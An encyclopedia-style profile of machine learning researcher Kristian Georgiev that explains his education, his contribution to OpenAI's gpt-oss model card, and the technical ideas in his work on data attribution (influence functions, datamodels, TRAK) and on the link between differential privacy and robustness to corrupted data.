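# Kristian Georgiev: education, research and career

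## Education, career and the study of data attribution

Kristian Georgiev is a machine learning researcher who studied at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and by August 2025 had contributed to two OpenAI models. Most of his papers since 2023 concern data attribution, which scores each example in a model's training data by its importance to a given output. He has also worked on machine unlearning, which changes a trained model so that it behaves as if chosen examples had never been in its training data. Both subjects concern what a model would have done if it had been trained on different data.

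### Education

Georgiev grew up in Bulgaria, where a school project in topology took him to EUCYS, a Europe-wide science fair for school students. He went on to a joint degree in mathematics and computer science at MIT, which he finished in 2021. At MIT he led a student club, AI@MIT. On his home page he mentions earlier work at Apple and at the data science company QuantCo, but gives no dates or duties for either.

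The student projects on the same page range from randomised algorithms for dividing graphs to the numerical solution of differential equations. Two are closer to Georgiev's later work. In one, Georgiev examined which individual units respond to which concepts in networks that had gone through robust training, which teaches a network to withstand small malicious changes to its input. These networks mostly used fewer units per high-level concept than ordinary ones did. The other was a visualisation of how the training error varies around the solutions found by meta-learning, which trains on many related tasks so that a new task takes only a few examples to learn.

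Georgiev's main undergraduate research also used meta-learning. It was a 2020–2021 project under Asuman Özdağlar in SuperUROP, an MIT research programme for undergraduates. MIT SuperUROP's profile page, *Kristian Georgiev*, gives the title as *Learning Symmetries from Data with Optimization-Based Meta Learning*. A symmetry here is a change to the input that should affect the output predictably or not at all. For example, a photograph of a cat still shows a cat when the image is shifted to the left. Convolutional neural networks, a standard design for image recognition, have this symmetry built in because they apply the same small filter at every position in the picture. They need less training data as a result, since they don't have to learn to recognise cats separately in each part of the picture. But their designers had to know about the symmetry in advance. Georgiev's project aimed to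 develop algorithms that find symmetries from the data and so need fewer examples. The profile describes the plan but gives no results.

His first publications also cover both subjects in that title. ML Anthology's list of his papers, *Georgiev, Kristian*, includes a 2021 paper with Özdağlar, Alireza Fallah and Aryan Mokhtari on the theory of meta-learning for agents that learn by trial and reward. In 2022 he published a paper with Hannah Lawrence, Andrew Dienes and Bobak Kiani on simple networks with built-in symmetries, and another with Samuel Hopkins on how privacy guarantees protect against corrupted data.

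None of these early titles is about tracing outputs back to training data. The change of subject coincides with Georgiev's doctoral study under Aleksander Mądry, an MIT computer scientist. Mądry co-authored every paper that ML Anthology lists for Georgiev from 2023 to 2025, and none of the earlier ones.

Georgiev's master's thesis in electrical engineering and computer science, *Data Attribution* (September 2023), presented TRAK, an attribution method that needs only a handful of trained models. The thesis, which Mądry advised, covers image classifiers and language models first and then diffusion models, which generate images. Another list of his publications, *Kristian Georgiev* on csauthors.net, runs to August 2025 and includes no doctoral thesis.

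### OpenAI

The last item on that list is OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, published on 5 August 2025. A model card describes how a developer built and tested a model. This one covers two reasoning models with open weights, which anyone may download, run and alter. It describes the models' design, training and benchmark scores, as well as tests of whether an attacker could fine-tune the larger model to give dangerous help with biological or cyber attacks.

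Georgiev is one of 124 people listed under "Contributors" in the document. The version that appeared as a paper three days later, *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (Agarwal, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025), lists him as an author. The names are in alphabetical order, with no posts, teams or division of labour, so the card does not show whether he worked on the safety tests or any other specific part, or what post he holds in 2026.

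### Collaborators

The card also lists Saachi Jain, Guillaume Leclerc and Hadi Salman, who had written papers with Georgiev in Mądry's circle. The table shows the card alongside the papers in ML Anthology's list.

| Collaborator | Papers with Georgiev | On the gpt-oss card |
|---|---|---|
| Aleksander Mądry | All the papers below, and *ContextCite* (2024) | No |
| Sung Min Park | *TRAK* (2023), *The Journey, Not the Destination* (2023), *Machine Unlearning via Simulated Oracle Matching* (2025) | No |
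| Andrew Ilyas | *TRAK*, *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023), *Improving Subgroup Robustness via Data Selection* (2024), *Machine Unlearning via Simulated Oracle Matching* | No |
| Guillaume Leclerc | *TRAK*, *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* | Yes |
| Hadi Salman | *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, *The Journey, Not the Destination* | Yes |
| Saachi Jain | *Better than Balancing* (2023), *Improving Subgroup Robustness via Data Selection* | Yes |
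| Seth Neel and Roy Rinberg | *Machine Unlearning via Simulated Oracle Matching* | No |

Park and Ilyas are Georgiev's most regular collaborators on data attribution, and both had worked on it before *TRAK*. *Andrew Ilyas*, a staff page from MIT's computer science laboratory (CSAIL), lists Ilyas as a graduate student there, on a project about making machine learning robust and reliable. Neel and Rinberg worked with Georgiev only on the unlearning paper.

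Jain's place at OpenAI is easier to establish than Georgiev's because she is also named in a second document from the same week. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), which lists Jain last of seven OpenAI authors, argued for safety training that concentrates on what a model outputs instead of on a yes-or-no decision to refuse. Mądry is not on the card's list of contributors, but he appears in its references as a co-author of OpenAI's work on SWE-bench Verified, a test of how well models fix real software.

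### The counterfactual question

Suppose a classifier trained on 50,000 labelled photographs labels a new photograph of a husky "wolf". Searching the training set for pictures that look like the husky would not reliably identify which ones caused the error, because resemblance does not show that a picture affected the label, and the pictures that did affect it might look quite different.

*Data Attribution at Scale*, the abstract of a tutorial at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning, defines data attribution broadly as the study of how data relate to a model's predictions. It focuses on "predictive data attribution", which treats attribution as the task of predicting what a model would have output if it had been trained on different data. For example, one might predict how an image classifier's output would change if certain photographs were removed from its training set.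 A major advantage of such a counterfactual prediction is that it can be checked by retraining the classifier without those photographs.

The training examples are z₁ to zₙ, and S is a subset of them. The number f(S) measures how a model trained only on S handles the husky, for example how strongly it favours "wolf" over the other labels. A counterfactual prediction estimates f(S) without training a model on S. The most obvious score for a single example zᵢ is the difference between f with all the data and f with all the data except zᵢ.

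Computing these scores by brute force would require training one extra model per example, or 50,000 extra models here. Even that may not be enough, because training is partly random. It starts from random parameters and goes through the examples in random order, so two runs on identical data give somewhat different values of f. The effect of one photograph can easily be smaller than that difference.

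### Influence functions

Statisticians had a shortcut for this long before deep learning. Give every example a weight, with all weights equal to 1 at the start, and describe training as the search for parameters θ that minimise the weighted sum of errors:

L(θ) = w₁ℓ(z₁, θ) + w₂ℓ(z₂, θ) + … + wₙℓ(zₙ, θ)

Here ℓ(zᵢ, θ) is the model's error on example zᵢ. Removing zᵢ means changing wᵢ from 1 to 0 and refitting the model. The ICML abstract uses the name "weighted refitting" for the general problem.

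An influence function is a way to avoid the refit. It estimates how the output would start to change if wᵢ moved by a tiny amount, using only derivatives at the model one already has:

change in f per unit of wᵢ ≈ −∇f · H⁻¹∇ℓ(zᵢ)

From right to left, ∇ℓ(zᵢ) is the gradient of the error on zᵢ, and the minus sign turns it into the direction in which changing the parameters reduces that error fastest. H is the matrix of second derivatives of L, and its inverse determines how far the parameters move in response. ∇f converts the shift in parameters into a shift in the output. To estimate the effect of removing zᵢ, one assumes that the output keeps changing linearly until wᵢ reaches 0.

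A simple example shows how well this can work. If the "model" is just the average of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, its value is 4. Removing the 10 lowers the average to 2.5, a change of −1.5. The influence function estimates this change as −(10 − 4)/5, or −1.2. The estimate is 20% too small, but the relative error shrinks as the data grow because each number carries less weight. With a thousand numbers, the error would be 0.1%.

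The formula works much less well for neural networks than for averages. It assumes that training has reached the bottom of a single valley in the error, and that removing an example moves the bottom slightly. A network's error has many valleys (it is "non-convex"), training often stops partway down one of them, and a change in the data can send the next run somewhere else entirely, which derivatives at the old spot can't predict. The matrix H is also very large. For a network with a million parameters, which is small by present standards, it has a trillion entries. Practical versions therefore approximate H, which adds more errors. Georgiev's thesis describes a trade-off between methods that are fast enough to run but can be inaccurate in non-convex settings, and methods that work in those settings but need too much computation.

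### Datamodels

One method on the computationally intensive side of that trade-off came from Georgiev's future co-authors. Ilyas, Park, Leclerc, Mądry and Logan Engstrom, another of Mądry's doctoral students, published *Datamodels: Predicting Predictions from Training Data* in 2022. Their method doesn't use derivatives. It treats training as a black box, runs it many times on different data, and fits a simple function to the results.

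That function is the datamodel. In its usual linear form it is

g(S) = b + a₁s₁ + a₂s₂ + … + aₙsₙ

where sᵢ is 1 if example zᵢ is in the subset S and 0 if it is not. The coefficient aᵢ is the attribution score of zᵢ: the amount by which the presence of that example raises or lowers the predicted output. The constant b is the baseline.

To fit the datamodel for the husky, one draws many random subsets of the training data, say half of it each time, and trains a fresh model on each subset. Each model yields one value of f(S). A regression then chooses b and the coefficients to bring g(S) close to f(S) across all the subsets, with a penalty on the total size of the coefficients. The penalty drives most of them to zero, on the assumption that only a few of the 50,000 photographs matter much for any one prediction. The same models can be reused for a different photograph by recording their outputs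 on it and running a new regression.

It isn't obvious that a plain sum could describe how a neural network's training data affect its output, and a small example shows what the sum captures and what it misses. Suppose that two near-identical huskies in the training set are labeled "wolf", and that either one is enough to cause a particular mistake. Let f be 1 when the mistake happens and 0 otherwise. Removing one husky doesn't change f, because the other is still there, so the obvious score described above is zero for both. A datamodel fitted without the penalty, on subsets that include each husky independently with probability one half, gives each a coefficient of 1/2, with a baseline of 1/4. The coefficients reflect the influence of both huskies, but the predictions are wrong because a sum can't represent the fact that either husky alone is enough. The datamodel predicts 1.25 with both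 huskies present, 0.75 with one and 0.25 with neither, where the true values are 1, 1 and 0.

Fitting a datamodel means training thousands of models, because the effects are small and the noise is large. A cruder version of the regression would score zᵢ by comparing the average output of models trained with it to the average output of models trained without it. If the outputs vary from model to model with a standard deviation of 1, and m models are split evenly between the two groups, the standard error of the comparison is 2/√m. If the photograph shifts the output by 0.05, m has to be 14,400 for that shift to be three standard errors from zero. Even then, among 50,000 photographs with no effect, about 135 would score at least that far from zero by chance. A regression with a penalty uses the data better, but it also has to detect small effects in a lot of noise.

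Training a small image classifier 14,400 times is feasible, since at a minute per run it takes ten days on one machine. Language models can require far more computation. OpenAI's 2025 model card put the training of gpt-oss-120b at the equivalent of 2.1 million hours on a single H100 chip. A thousand such runs would take more than two years on 100,000 of those chips. TRAK was an attempt to get comparable accuracy from a handful of trained models. Datamodel Matching, the method in Georgiev's unlearning paper, later used attribution to predict what a model would output without the data it was supposed to forget.

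## Early theory: how privacy protects against corrupted data

Before he took up data attribution, Georgiev worked with Samuel Hopkins, a theoretical computer scientist at MIT, on private statistical methods, whose results can't depend much on any one example in the data. In *Privacy Induces Robustness* (2022), they proved that a method with a strong enough privacy guarantee also stays accurate when somebody has tampered with part of its data.

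### Privacy and robustness

Suppose a hospital publishes the average of some measurement over 1,000 patients. Anyone who knows 999 of the values can work out the last one. Differential privacy prevents this by making the published result partly random. A randomised method M is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets X and X′ that differ in one person's entry, and for any set T of possible results,

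Pr[M(X) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(X′) ∈ T]

A smaller ε means stronger privacy. At ε = 0.1, one person's data can make a result at most about 11% more likely, and at ε = 1, at most about 2.7 times as likely. If all the hospital's measurements lie between 0 and 1, one patient can move the average by at most 0.001. The hospital can then get ε-privacy by adding random noise to the average. The noise has a typical size of 0.001/ε and is drawn from the Laplace distribution, whose tails shrink exponentially.

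A robust estimator stays accurate even when some of the data is bad. For example, changing the 10 to 10,000 in the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 moves their average from 4 to 2,002 but leaves their median at 3. In Georgiev and Hopkins's model, an adversary looks at all n samples and replaces up to a fraction η of them with anything. An estimator is η-robust if its answer is still accurate after these changes.

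Privacy is stricter than robustness in one way, because it has to hold for every possible dataset, while robustness only has to hold for typical samples from a well-behaved distribution. But the privacy inequality only covers a change to a single entry, whereas a robust estimator may have to withstand changes to 10% of the data.

### Why private methods resist corruption

Cynthia Dwork and Jing Lei had pointed out in 2009 that private methods tolerate about 1/ε corrupted samples, or about one sample when ε = 1. Georgiev and Hopkins derived a much stronger guarantee from the same idea by accounting for how rarely the method fails.

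Let B be the set of unacceptable results, and suppose that on the clean data X₀ the method lands in B with probability at most β. An adversary now changes k samples. Make the changes one at a time, which gives a chain of datasets X₀, X₁, …, Xₖ, each differing from the last in one entry. The privacy inequality applies to B at every link:

Pr[M(X₁) ∈ B] ≤ e^ε · β

Pr[M(X₂) ∈ B] ≤ e^ε · e^ε · β = e^(2ε) · β

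and so on, up to

Pr[M(Xₖ) ∈ B] ≤ e^(εk) · β

With ε = 1 and 10 of 1,000 samples corrupted, the factor e^(εk) is about 22,000. A failure probability of one in a million therefore rises to at most about 2.2%.

The hospital's noisy average comes close to this limit. At ε = 1, it misses the true average by more than 0.0138 about once in a million times. Ten falsified measurements can shift the average by 0.01. The error then exceeds 0.0138 if the noise adds more than 0.0038 in the same direction, which happens 1.1% of the time.

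The bound reaches 100% when k is log(1/β)/ε, which is 13 samples in the example, so the method tolerates a corrupted fraction of roughly log(1/β)/(εn). Tolerating 100 corrupted samples out of 1,000 would require a failure probability below e^−100, or about 4 × 10^−44. The usual way to make a randomised algorithm more reliable is to run it repeatedly and combine the answers, but each run reveals a little more about the data. For many problems in d dimensions, though, the number of samples the best private methods need grows with d + log(1/β), so lowering β to e^−d at most doubles it.

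Many practical systems use a weaker form, (ε, δ)-privacy, which adds a small constant δ to the right-hand side of the inequality. Each link of the chain then adds its own δ, which the later links multiply. After k changes the failure probability is at most e^(εk) · (β + kδ). In the example, a δ of one in ten thousand raises the bound above 100%, so it guarantees nothing. To tolerate a constant fraction of corrupted samples, δ must shrink exponentially with n, but users usually choose a much larger value. For the task of learning a distribution from samples, the limitation goes beyond this proof. *Distribution Learnability and Robustness* (2024) shows that learnability under pure ε-privacy implies robust learnability, but learnability under (ε, δ)-privacy does not.

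### Sparse mean estimation and the cost of speed

The proof takes only a few lines, and most of the paper is about the result's consequences. If any fast private method is also robust, then any problem that is hard to solve quickly and robustly is also hard to solve quickly and privately.

The main example is sparse mean estimation, which means estimating d averages when at most s of them differ from zero. For example, a drug might alter the activity of 20 genes out of 1,000, and each patient supplies one noisy measurement per gene. Without privacy or robustness, the task is easy. One can average each measurement over the patients and keep the largest averages, which takes on the order of s · log d patients, or about 140 here, ignoring constant factors. Private and robust methods can work with a similar number of patients, but the ones in the paper take exponential time. One of them scores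 every possible set of 20 genes, of which there are about 3 × 10^41.

Matthew Brennan and Guy Bresler had given evidence that fast robust methods need more data. For a fixed accuracy, and leaving out logarithmic factors, a fast method that tolerates a corrupted fraction η needs at least s²η² samples. Write L for log(1/β). A fast private method tolerates η = L/(εn), and substituting this gives, for fixed ε,

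n ≥ (s · L)^(2/3)

Slow methods need only about s + L samples. The difference is largest when L is about equal to s, where fast methods need s^(4/3) samples and slow ones about s. With s = 1,000 nonzero averages, fast methods need ten times as many samples. Georgiev and Hopkins conjectured that fast methods actually need s² + L, which would be about a thousand times as many.

The result applies only to methods that almost never fail. Their failure probability β must be below 2^(−ε√n), which is 2^−100 for 10,000 samples and ε = 1. A fast private method that fails one time in a hundred could still work with fewer samples.

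It also depends on an unproved assumption about cliques, which are groups of points in a network that are all connected to each other. If each pair among a million points is connected with probability one half, the largest clique that arises by chance has fewer than 40 points. Somebody could plant a larger one by secretly connecting 500 of the points to each other. The planted clique conjecture is that no fast algorithm can reliably distinguish such a network from a purely random one if the planted clique is much smaller than √N, where N is the number of points (here √N is 1,000). Brennan and Bresler's *Reducibility and Statistical-Computational Gaps from Secret Leakage* (2020) makes the stronger assumption that the problem stays hard even when the algorithm gets a small hint about where the clique is.

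The evidence for the original conjecture is considerable but indirect. No one has found a fast algorithm for the smaller cliques despite decades of effort, and *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (2026) lists several broad families of algorithms that fail on them. Researchers are confident enough in the conjecture that *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography* (2026) bases a public-key encryption scheme partly on it.

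The table compares the paper's methods with an earlier one for fixed accuracy and ε, omitting logarithmic factors in d and R. The user has to supply R, a limit on the size of the mean, in advance.

| Method | Running time | Samples needed | Guaranteed to tolerate a near-constant corrupted fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive selection | Exponential | s + L | Yes |
| Sum of squares | Polynomial | s² + L | Yes |
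| Threshold | Linear | s² · L | No |
| Peeling (Cai, Wang and Zhang, 2021) | Linear | R · s^1.5 · L | No |

The sum-of-squares algorithm is the paper's main technical contribution. It starts from a guess of zero and repeatedly steps towards the true mean, keeping only the s largest entries each time. To choose a direction privately, it scores each candidate by how many samples lie far along it, then picks one at random, strongly favouring high scores. One person's data can change a score by at most 1, which limits what the choice reveals about them.

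This algorithm works only when s is at least d^0.4, and the lower bound applies only when s is well below √d. With a million measurements, both apply only between about 250 and 1,000 nonzero averages. The algorithm also matches the proved lower bound only when L is about s², where slow methods need about s² samples too. How many more samples fast algorithms need than slow ones at less extreme failure probabilities remained an open question.

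Threshold, the practical option, averages the samples in small batches and counts, for each coordinate, how many batch averages exceed a cutoff. An extreme value adds no more to the count than a moderate one, so a poor guess at R does little harm. Georgiev and Hopkins tested it on synthetic data with 1,000 samples, 1,000 coordinates and 20 nonzero averages between −10 and 10. When they gave the algorithms only a range of −20 to 20 for the averages, the peeling method's error doubled, while Threshold's barely changed. But Threshold's sample size is multiplied by L, so the theorem guarantees robustness only to corruption of about 1/s² of the samples, or one in 400 here.

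Another of the paper's results rests on a much safer assumption, that NP-hard problems have no fast solutions. In parity learning, each label records whether an odd or even number of some hidden set of switches is on, and the learner has to find a rule that predicts the labels. Linear algebra solves this quickly when all the labels are right, but with some wrong labels it is NP-hard, which means that a fast solution would give fast solutions to a huge class of problems that most computer scientists believe have none. A fast private learner that failed rarely enough, without needing many more samples, could cope with the wrong labels, so if the assumption holds, no such learner exists.

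### From robustness back to privacy

Hopkins, Kamath and colleagues (2022) and Asi, Ullman and Zakynthinou (2023) soon proved a converse independently of each other, in *Robustness Implies Privacy in Statistical Estimation* and *From Robustness to Privacy and Back* respectively. Both papers turn a robust estimator into a private one in essentially the same way. Each possible answer t has a score, which is the smallest number of samples one would have to change to make the robust estimator output t. The private estimator picks an answer at random, with probability proportional to the weight e^(−ε · score/2). Changing one person's data changes any score by at most 1, so each weight, and the total of all the weights, changes by a factor of at most e^(ε/2). An answer's probability is its weight divided by the total, so it changes by a factor of at most e^ε, as the definition of privacy requires.

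The median is an example of how robustness makes the result accurate. For the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, the answer 3 has a score of 0, the answer 4 has a score of 1, and any answer above 10 has a score of 3. With 1,001 numbers, an answer above the largest would have a score of 501 and, at ε = 1, a weight of about e^−250. The average is not robust, because changing one number can move it anywhere, so every wrong answer has a score of 1.

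Each wrong answer is unlikely, but the number of wrong answers grows exponentially with the dimension d, so the estimator has to withstand a corrupted fraction of about (d · log R + log(1/β))/(εn), where R now limits the range of answers. The fraction in the opposite direction was log(1/β)/(εn). The two fractions nearly agree when d is small, and Asi and colleagues used this to prove that the best achievable errors for private and for robust estimation are essentially the same in low dimensions. Their guarantee is weaker by a factor of about d in high dimensions.

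This construction can be extremely slow because computing a score may require searching through all possible datasets. Hopkins and colleagues made it fast for some robust estimators based on sums of squares. For the mean of a d-dimensional Gaussian, this gave the first fast ε-private method with a nearly optimal sample size. Earlier fast methods needed more data or gave a weaker form of privacy.

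Later work found that fast methods have extra error even there. A private estimate of a mean has two errors: the sample average differs from the true mean, and the private answer differs from the sample average. The first is usually larger, which makes the second hard to see. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026) isolated the second error in *Computation-Utility-Privacy Tradeoffs in Bayesian Estimation*. Without constants and logarithms, this error is d/(εn) for slow methods, and fast methods add a term of d^(3/4)/(ε^(1/2) · n^(3/4)). With d = 100, n = 10,000 and ε = 1, the error for slow methods is 0.01 and the extra term is about 0.03, while the sampling error is 0.1.

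To show that fast methods can't avoid the extra term, Chen and colleagues first proved a limit for robust estimation, then used Georgiev and Hopkins's theorem to extend it to privacy. Their limit again concerns very small failure probabilities, around e^−d. It assumes that no fast algorithm can tell two situations apart if no simple polynomial of the data can, but it doesn't need the planted clique conjecture.

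### Meta-reinforcement learning and equivariant networks

Georgiev's 2021 paper with Fallah, Mokhtari and Özdağlar, *On the Convergence Theory of Debiased Model-Agnostic Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, is in the same field as his undergraduate project. It examines whether an agent can provably learn a starting policy that adapts to a new task after one or a few small updates. The agent must estimate the effect of those updates from a limited number of trial runs, and a careless estimate is biased. The paper gives an algorithm that removes the bias, along with bounds on how many steps and trial runs it needs to get close to a stationary point, where small changes to the starting policy no longer bring a noticeable improvement. A stationary point can still be far from the best policy.

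The 2022 paper with Lawrence, Dienes and Kiani, *Implicit Bias of Linear Equivariant Networks*, concerns networks with built-in symmetries, such as rotations or permutations. Many settings of a network's parameters can fit the same data, and the paper examines which of them ordinary training selects. For linear networks that sort inputs into two classes, it proves that training favours solutions that have a simple (low-rank) structure when broken down into the symmetry's basic patterns, a generalisation of Fourier analysis. The theorem doesn't directly cover practical networks, because they are not linear. *On the Implicit Bias of Linear Equivariant Steerable Networks* (2023) raises a more specific objection, that the networks in the theorem do not respect the symmetry from input to output, so the result can't explain why networks that do respect it perform better on new data.

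## Tracing a model's outputs to their sources

Datamodels predict fairly well how training data affect a classifier's output, but fitting them requires training thousands of models. In *TRAK*, Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) set out to make similar predictions with 5 to 100 models. They also defined a test for attribution methods, the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which researchers still use.

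### The linear datamodeling score

To compute the LDS, one draws m random subsets of the training data, all of the same size, and trains a model on each. For a given output, each subset S then has a true value f(S), which comes from the trained model, and a predicted value g(S), which is the sum of the attribution scores of the examples in S. The LDS is the rank correlation between the two lists:

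LDS = ρ( [f(S₁), …, f(Sₘ)], [g(S₁), …, g(Sₘ)] )

The LDS is 1 if the subsets are in the same order by predicted value as by true value, and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. Suppose that three subsets have predicted values of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1, and true values of 2.1, 1.7 and 1.9. The predicted order has the first subset in the right place but the other two swapped, so the LDS is 0.5.

The LDS measures only whether predictions are in the right order, so a method can get a perfect score with predictions that are all ten times too small. Random variation in training lowers the LDS, even for a method that predicts the average outcome perfectly. To reduce this noise, Park and colleagues trained five models on each of 100 random halves of the data and averaged their outputs. They then averaged the LDS over 2,000 test examples.

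### How TRAK works

For a classifier that gives the correct label a probability p, TRAK attributes the margin:

f = log(p / (1 − p))

With this choice, the usual training error, −log p, equals log(1 + e^(−f)). That is also the error in logistic regression, a standard statistical method for yes-or-no questions in which f is a weighted sum of the inputs. In a neural network, f depends on the parameters in a much more complicated way, so the first step is to replace it with a linear approximation around the trained parameters θ*:

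f(z, θ) ≈ f(z, θ*) + ∇f(z, θ*) · (θ − θ*)

This approximation turns the network into a logistic regression whose input for each example is a gradient with one number per parameter. The error of a logistic regression is convex, so the classical methods for estimating the effect of removing an example apply again. However, the approximation describes only the end of training, when the gradients hardly change, and leaves out the earlier stage, when the network's features develop quickly.

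The gradients are too long to work with directly, so the second step multiplies each one by a random matrix P, which shortens it to k numbers: φ = Pᵀ∇f. Random projections roughly preserve the inner products between gradients, and the regression depends only on those. For a model with 300 million parameters and k = 1,024, storing P would take more than a terabyte, so Park and colleagues' software generates the entries of P as they are needed. Projection adds random error to the scores, which a larger k reduces. But the LDS eventually fell as k rose, perhaps because a smaller k also keeps the regression from fitting noise.

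The third step estimates what happens when training example i is left out. It starts from the parameters fitted to all the data and takes one step of Newton's method, which approximates the error by a simple bowl and jumps to the bottom. For logistic regression, the resulting change in the margin of a test example z is

τᵢ = φ(z)ᵀ(ΦᵀRΦ)⁻¹φᵢ · (1 − pᵢ) / (1 − hᵢ)

The rows of Φ are the projected gradients of the training examples, R is a diagonal matrix with entries pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), and hᵢ measures how much example i affects its own prediction. TRAK leaves out R and hᵢ:

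τᵢ = φ(z)ᵀ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹φᵢ · (1 − pᵢ)

A positive score means that the example raises the margin. For the husky that the classifier labels "wolf", the photographs that led to the mistake should have negative scores. The inverse matrix gives less weight to gradient directions that many photographs share. The last factor gives less weight to photographs that the model labels confidently. At 99.9% confidence, this factor is 0.001.

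Park and colleagues tested each part of the formula on the cats and dogs in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. TRAK's version had an LDS of 0.499. Removing the inverse matrix lowered this to 0.056, and removing the factor (1 − pᵢ) lowered it to 0.391. Leaving out hᵢ made no difference, but restoring R, which the theory calls for, lowered the LDS to 0.403. Leaving out R does distort the size of the scores, though a change in scale alone doesn't affect the LDS. R's entries are never more than 1/4, so without R an example's estimated effect on itself is at least four times smaller than in the full formula.

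The fourth step averages over M models, each trained on a random half of the data. This smooths out the randomness of training and helps with near-duplicates, since some models are trained on only one of the pair. The step takes up most of TRAK's computation, but it matters a great deal, because a single model scored only 0.096 on cats and dogs. Using several snapshots from the same training run in place of separately trained models reduces the computation. On all ten classes of CIFAR-10, 100 snapshots from five runs scored 0.329, compared with 0.355 for 100 separate runs.

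Finally, TRAK moves every score towards zero by an amount λ and sets the scores smaller than λ to exactly zero. This removes noise if only a few examples matter, but it also discards the combined effect of many weak ones. It improved the results on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a much larger image collection with 1,000 classes, but not on tasks with two classes. The full formula is

TRAK(z) = Sλ( [average of φₘ(z)ᵀ(ΦₘᵀΦₘ)⁻¹Φₘᵀ] · [average of Qₘ] )

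Both averages run over the M models. Qₘ is a diagonal matrix containing the values of 1 − pᵢ for model m, and Sλ is the final thresholding step.

### Results in 2023

The table shows Park and colleagues' main comparison. ResNet-9 and ResNet-18 are image classifiers, and BERT is a language model that the team fine-tuned on QNLI, a test of whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. The times are for one A100 chip.

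| Task | TRAK | Datamodels | Influence functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-9 | LDS 0.271 (20 models, 20 minutes) | LDS 0.199 (5,000 models, 2,500 minutes) | LDS 0.037 |
| QNLI, BERT | LDS 0.416 (10 models, 640 minutes) | LDS 0.344 (20,000 models, 176,000 minutes) | LDS 0.114 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | LDS 0.188 (100 models, 2,920 minutes) | LDS 0.145 (30,000 models, 525,000 minutes) | LDS 0.037 |

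Datamodels took 125 to 275 times as long in these comparisons and still scored lower. They can score higher than TRAK with even more models, but Park and colleagues estimate that TRAK is 100 to 1,000 times faster overall at equal accuracy on CIFAR-10 and QNLI. However, a correlation of 0.27 is weak in absolute terms. With 100 models, TRAK reached 0.413 on CIFAR-10 and 0.589 on QNLI.

In other tests, Park and colleagues removed the training examples that TRAK ranked highest and retrained the model. One test used CLIP, a type of model that learns to match images with captions. For each of 100 image–caption pairs, they removed the 400 training examples with the highest TRAK scores, less than 0.5% of the data. The similarity between the model's representations of the image and its caption fell by 0.36 on a normalised scale. Removing the 400 examples whose CLIP representations were most similar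 to the pair's lowered the similarity by only 0.11. Removing those chosen by TracIn, an older method that compares gradients during training, had no significant effect.

One test used facts learned by a 300-million-parameter version of the language model mT5. Its training data were short encyclopedia passages labeled with the facts they state. BM25, an ordinary text-search method, was much better than TRAK at finding the passages that state a given fact. On a scale where 1 means that a correct passage always comes first, BM25 scored 0.77, TRAK 0.42 and TracIn 0.09.

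Park and colleagues then chose 50 facts that the model had learned in fine-tuning, and repeated the fine-tuning without the passages that each method had picked out. Accuracy on those facts fell by 34% without TRAK's passages, but by 10% without BM25's. Removing every passage labelled as stating one of the facts lowered it by 12%. There were fewer labelled passages (10,780, against 17,914 for TRAK), but BM25's list was slightly longer than TRAK's, so the number removed doesn't explain TRAK's larger effect. A passage that supports a statement isn't necessarily one that caused the model to make it. The model may have combined facts from several passages or picked up a pattern of wording. For example, it could learn from a sentence about Bulgarians that people from Korea are called Koreans.

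### Later findings on TRAK

Park and colleagues showed that TRAK worked in these experiments, but they did not show how much error each approximation adds. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (Tong, Zou and colleagues, 2026) calculates this error for models with fewer parameters than training examples. It compares a training example's influence on itself, which should be strong, with its influence on an unrelated test example, which should be weak. With n training examples and a true parameter vector of length B, the strong influence is on the order of B²/n and the weak influence is on the order of B/n.

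The linear approximation introduces an error as large as the influence for both strong and weak influences, so TRAK's exact ranking of examples can be badly wrong. But strong influences remain about B times larger than weak ones. The error from the Newton step is negligible. Projecting from d parameters to k numbers does more damage because it shrinks strong influences more than weak ones, multiplying the strong ones by k/d and the weak ones by √(k/d). This reduces the ratio between them to about B√(k/d), so k must be much larger than d/B² for strong influences to remain distinguishable from weak ones.

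In a simulation with 200 parameters, Tong and colleagues divided the 5th percentile of the strong influences by the 95th percentile of the weak ones. The true ratio was 1.66. It fell to 1.49 after the linear approximation and the Newton step, and to 0.89 after projection from 200 dimensions to 50, so the two groups overlapped. In the mT5 experiment, TRAK still found passages that mattered, even though projection reduced 300 million dimensions to 4,000. The theorem doesn't cover that model or many modern networks, because they have far more parameters than training examples.

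Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), two of Georgiev's regular co-authors, introduced a more accurate method in *MAGIC*. It computes the influence function exactly instead of approximating it at the end of training. It works backwards through the whole training run, adding up how each example's weight affected the output through each update. Storing every intermediate state of the model would take too much memory, so the method saves some and recomputes the rest.

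TRAK predicts the average result of retraining, whereas MAGIC fixes the starting parameters and the order of the data and predicts the result for one particular model. When Ilyas and Engstrom removed a random 1% of CIFAR-10, MAGIC's LDS was 0.96, while older methods, including TRAK, reached about 0.25. For Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, MAGIC's LDS was 0.97, and the older methods did no better than guessing. Some of this gap comes from the test, because fixing the randomness removes noise that no method could predict and tests TRAK on something it wasn't designed to predict. TRAK's predictions were also of the wrong order of magnitude, which the LDS doesn't penalise.

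MAGIC is still a linear estimate, so it becomes less accurate as more data are removed. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) measured its LDS on CIFAR-10 as 0.91 with 1% of the data removed and 0.78 with 5% removed. MAGIC also requires a training procedure that responds smoothly to small changes in the data, and many standard procedures do not.

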